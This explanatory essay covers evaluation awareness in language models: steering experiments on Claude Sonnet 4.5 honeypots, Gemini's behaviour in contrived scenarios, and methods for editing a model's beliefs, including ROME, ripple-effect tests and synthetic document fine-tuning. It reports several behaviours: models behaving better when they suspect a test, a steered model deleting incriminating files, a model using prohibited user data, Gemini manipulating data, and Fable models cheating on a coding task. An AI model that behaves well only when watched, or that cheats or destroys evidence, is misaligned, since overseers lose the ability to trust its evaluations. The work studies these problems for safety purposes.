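The main test used 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong when it seems nobody will notice. The table also shows two other tests and, where available, the results for the older Claude Sonnet 4.

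| Test | Responses mentioning a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned a test. With most of them, the model took misaligned actions in 1% to 5% of cases or in none. The sabotage result is weak evidence, since a few percent of 50 prompts is only one or a few responses.

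In one honeypot, the model worked for a company that had shared proprietary techniques with students, and it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window. Without steering, it refused to delete evidence and didn't mention a test. When researchers suppressed the testing direction, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that the model had refused partly because of an unstated awareness that it was being tested.

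An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often than the final one and misbehaved slightly more. Steering affected it more strongly, and steering along some directions made it take misaligned actions on the honeypots more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Training had therefore improved the model's behaviour in some way that didn't depend on awareness of tests.

Researchers have also strengthened a model's belief that it is being evaluated. A summary of *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and injecting it reduced such behaviour, but gives no figures for the size of either effect.

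### Random directions and side effects

Steering a model strongly enough might make it behave badly, whatever the direction represents. To test this, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same length as the ten chosen for their meaning. The random features reduced mentions of a test less than the chosen ones did, and they produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots. This is good evidence that the effects of the chosen features depended on what those features represent. The evidence is weaker for the four directions taken from pairs of prompts, including the one that led to the deleted files, because the researchers did not scale those to a common length.

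Random features may also be too easy a comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, a model released in February 2026, using a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone. According to gentic.news, the team also steered with control directions taken from other contrasting texts, which changed the blackmail rate about as much as the directions for test awareness did. This account is second-hand and concerns a different model, but if it is right, a direction taken from any two meaningful sentences may disturb behaviour enough to mislead a researcher who compares it only with random directions.

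Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour under steering also looked unnatural. It deleted the files without first reasoning about the deletion, though it usually does reason first in misaligned responses. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been taking every action the scenario offered without considering the ethics, or that steering had impaired its reasoning.

The researchers saw something similar in longer tests, in which another model played out 50 scenarios over many turns. They had to steer more gently to keep the output coherent. In one scenario, the model could win a competition by training on real users' data marked "do not use". It left the data out when it wasn't steered, but when the researchers suppressed "fake or suspicious content", it wrote that it was violating the policy and used the data anyway. The result is odd if steering had only changed "test" to "real use", because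 misusing real people's data is worse than misusing invented data.

Anthropic offers an explanation that requires no scheming. Noticing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so suppressing that awareness would remove the reminder. The directions might also represent ethical behaviour along with awareness of tests. The researchers can't rule this out but think it less likely, because the prompts they used to find the directions don't mention good or bad conduct.

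To check whether the features matter without steering, they also sampled ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier version and measured four of the features. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. So even if the steering works as intended, these features explain little of the variation in the model's normal behaviour.

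Edits to Othello-GPT's board were easier to judge, because the rules of Othello determine which moves should become legal when a disc changes colour. Nobody knows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 should behave once it takes a scenario to be real, because the experiment was meant to find that out. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by using a model trained, partly on documents describing its own habits, to add type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to Python code during tests but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model act as if deployed even in a test. This shows that steering can work when the belief has a known effect on behaviour, but not that a given direction found in Claude or GLM-5 represents the belief.

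### Several beliefs under one name

Setting a variable to "not a test" also assumes that "test" means one thing to the model. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* questions this for Gemini. The researchers collected 400 runs of office tasks that conflict with ethical rules, 60 runs of a number-guessing game in which the model could cheat, and 100 runs of a blackmail scenario. A second language model read Gemini's full reasoning and flagged the runs in which Gemini clearly took the situation to be contrived. Gemini behaved unethically in the flagged runs almost as often as it did overall.

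The researchers then sorted the runs by what Gemini seemed to think was going on.

| What Gemini took the situation to be | Unethical actions compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap designed to provoke a violation | Avoided |
| A safety evaluation | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play | More |

In one run, Gemini recognised "a classic AI ethics test", manipulated the data anyway and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle". Google DeepMind acknowledges that these correlations do not show that Gemini's interpretation of a scenario caused its behaviour. The results do suggest that two modes are too few. Livingstone's engineers gave a power switch seven modes because a switch that is stuck on needs a different response from one that has tripped. If an operator suppressed everything that marks a scenario as contrived, Gemini might behave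 better or worse, depending on which of the four beliefs it had held.

The researchers also argue that steering is more useful for models that behave perfectly in a test. If such a model misbehaves after steering, the misbehaviour is worth reporting even if it turns out to be a side effect. If a model like Gemini behaves better after steering, this is weak evidence that it would behave well in real use.

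### Tests of newer models in 2026

Developers' later reports cover how often models believe they are being tested in more detail than how that belief affects behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in the autumn, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more: 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

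cheema objects that the system card barely estimates how the awareness changed behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is fair, because a judge's view that awareness shaped a choice doesn't tell a reader whether the model would have chosen something better or worse without it. OpenAI added a related caution to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication: an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and readers should interpret it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

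Developers could also try to train a model so that a wrong belief about whether it is being tested does not matter. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. This approach would not work for most hardware modes, because the right action often depends on the mode, such as whether a valve is open.

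### Editing a fact in the weights

Steering has to continue for as long as the operator wants its effect. To change a lasting fact, researchers can edit the weights once. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called ROME, for rank-one model editing. It treats one matrix in the network as a memory that returns a value when given a key:

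v = Wk

The key k is a list of activations that identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value v carries information about it to later layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied ROME to a different kind of network, sets out the steps. Suppose an operator wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. Researchers first run the model on a sentence about the Space Needle and record the key k* at the subject's last token. They then search for a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the memory returned it. Finally, they change the matrix so that k* retrieves v*:

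W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) qᵀ / (qᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives the old value Wk* plus the difference v* − Wk*, which add up to v*. The edit also changes the value for another key k by the same difference multiplied by qᵀk / qᵀk*, so the list q determines how much other values change. If this ratio is 0.02 for the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge's value moves 2% as far as the Space Needle's. ROME calculates q from k* and a sample of keys from ordinary text, which keeps the ratio small for most other subjects.

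The formula gives less protection to other facts about the same subject. The network processes text from left to right, so the key at the end of "The Space Needle" is the same whether the next words are "is in" or "was designed by", and both prompts retrieve the new value. The search for v* therefore has to find a value that changes the model's answer about the city but not its answer about the architect. A second edit to the Space Needle will conflict with the first because both use the same key.

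The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how this structure can help identify which layer someone has edited. An operator who kept a copy of the added matrix could undo the edit by subtracting it. To find a change in Livingstone, ground staff could just compare two versions of its readable model.

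### Consequences that don't follow

Correcting one mode in Livingstone also updated whatever followed from it, but a language model stores many such consequences as separate facts. Meng and colleagues found that even a fact and its reverse are stored separately. Changing how a model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so an operator needs two edits. They did not test ROME on logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, the kinds a diagnosis depends on.

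In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen and colleagues (2023) systematically tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. They call these further changes ripple effects. If someone edits a model to say that Johnny Depp has a son called Jack, for instance, Jack should also become the brother of Depp's daughter. On their benchmark, RippleEdits, the leading editing methods often failed to produce such changes. The test is fairly lenient, since it covers implications at most two steps from the edit. Livingstone routinely had to follow longer chains, such as from a switch through a driver to a valve and then to the flow in a pipe.

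An edit can leave it unclear what should follow, so a model's failure to draw an expected implication isn't always a fault in the editing method. If the Space Needle is in Paris, either someone moved it or someone built it there, and the two histories imply different answers about the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle. Livingstone's engineers settled such questions in advance by writing rules only for the consequences the spacecraft needed. Correcting a real error is easier because the actual world determines which consequences are right, but the operator still has to find them all.

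*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites methods for resolving conflicts between edits to the same subject and for limiting the harm editing does to a model's general abilities. It also cites ChainEdit, which uses logical rules to spread an edit to related facts. ChainEdit's approach is close to Livingstone's, except that the rules are outside the language model and each consequence becomes another edit.

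### Training on documents about a changed world

A model learned its facts from text, so another way to change what it takes to be true is to train it on more text. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers describe a world in which the new fact is true. They then have a language model generate many documents that could come from that world, and train the target model on them.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) used three measures to test how deeply models adopt facts from such training. The first was generality, or whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as rough numerical estimates several logical steps away. The second was whether the model kept to the fact when someone challenged it or when the model examined its own answer. The third was whether linear probes showed that the model represented the fact like its genuine knowledge.

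Document training often passed these tests, while weight editing and simple prompting did not implant facts deeply. Document training failed for facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. These were easier to dislodge, and the probes could distinguish them from real knowledge. This is some reassurance about deliberate tampering, since the most far-fetched falsehoods are the hardest to implant. A correction would usually fit the rest of the model's knowledge, so it should be easier to implant, although these experiments tested only false facts.

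An implanted falsehood also makes what the model takes to be true differ from what is true, which ordinary test questions for truth probes seldom do. If a probe scores the falsehood like a fact, it is probably tracking the model's belief. It might instead be tracking how likely the statement is as text, because training on the documents used to implant the falsehood raises that likelihood too.

Slocum and colleagues also tested what makes the documents effective. They started with poor documents that were vague, contradicted the description of the changed world and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them to improve one quality at a time. Making them more consistent with the description or stating the new fact more directly helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. In a further test, it made little difference whether the documents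 were attributed to well-known institutions, invented ones or no one.

Because consistency matters, the model that writes the training documents has to work out many of the fact's implications before training starts. In Livingstone, the constraint model did this after the change. Any implication the writing model gets wrong becomes part of the training data. The correction then lasts beyond the conversation without further steering, much as a new rule on Earth Observing One would have survived a restart. But it requires a training run, and nobody can read the resulting weights to confirm what else has changed.

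### Telling the model in its prompt

The simplest way to correct a model is to state the correction in the prompt. An operator needs no access to activations or weights, and can specify exactly what should change. Cohen and colleagues found that this method scored better on RippleEdits than the editing methods did. One likely reason is that the model can combine the correction with its other knowledge when it produces an answer, as Livingstone combined a new mode with its rules.

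Slocum and colleagues found that prompting doesn't implant facts deeply, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two tests measure different things. A model can draw the right conclusion from a statement and still abandon the statement when someone disputes it. The first test matters more if a correction only has to hold for one answer, and the second matters more if it has to hold through a long conversation with a doubtful user.

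Prompts can change a model's beliefs about its situation more than steering does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used a model whose output contained a marker that depended on whether the model took a situation to be a test. The marker became more frequent when a sentence added to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) stated that this was an evaluation. A sentence stating that it was not an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero on every dataset. The best steering vector had less effect than these sentences.

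However, telling the model that it was deployed worked much less well than telling it that it was not being evaluated. According to the paper, both can be true at once, since a developer can test a deployed model. The model could therefore accept that it was deployed and still infer from the rest of the prompt that it was being tested. In Livingstone's model, a switch could not be on and off at once, so declaring it on always ruled out off. With a language model, the operator writing the prompt has to check which alternatives a statement leaves open.

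Models can also reject what a prompt tells them. The honeypots for Claude Sonnet 4.5 presented their companies and emails as real, but in over 80% of cases the model wrote that it was being tested. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely in two states can't shift belief between them. A test designer can write "this is real" as easily as anyone else, so a careful model should give little weight to that sentence on its own. This makes the model harder to fool, but it also makes it harder for an honest operator to correct the model when it is wrong.

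A prompt's effect also varies between models that seem closely related. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then told them in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
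| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and tested this line in only one environment. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. The small change for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. It may have ignored the line, or it may already have taken the task to be a test, or it may have accepted the line and cheated anyway. An operator would respond differently in each case, and would need a reading of the model's activations, as well as its behaviour, to tell them apart.
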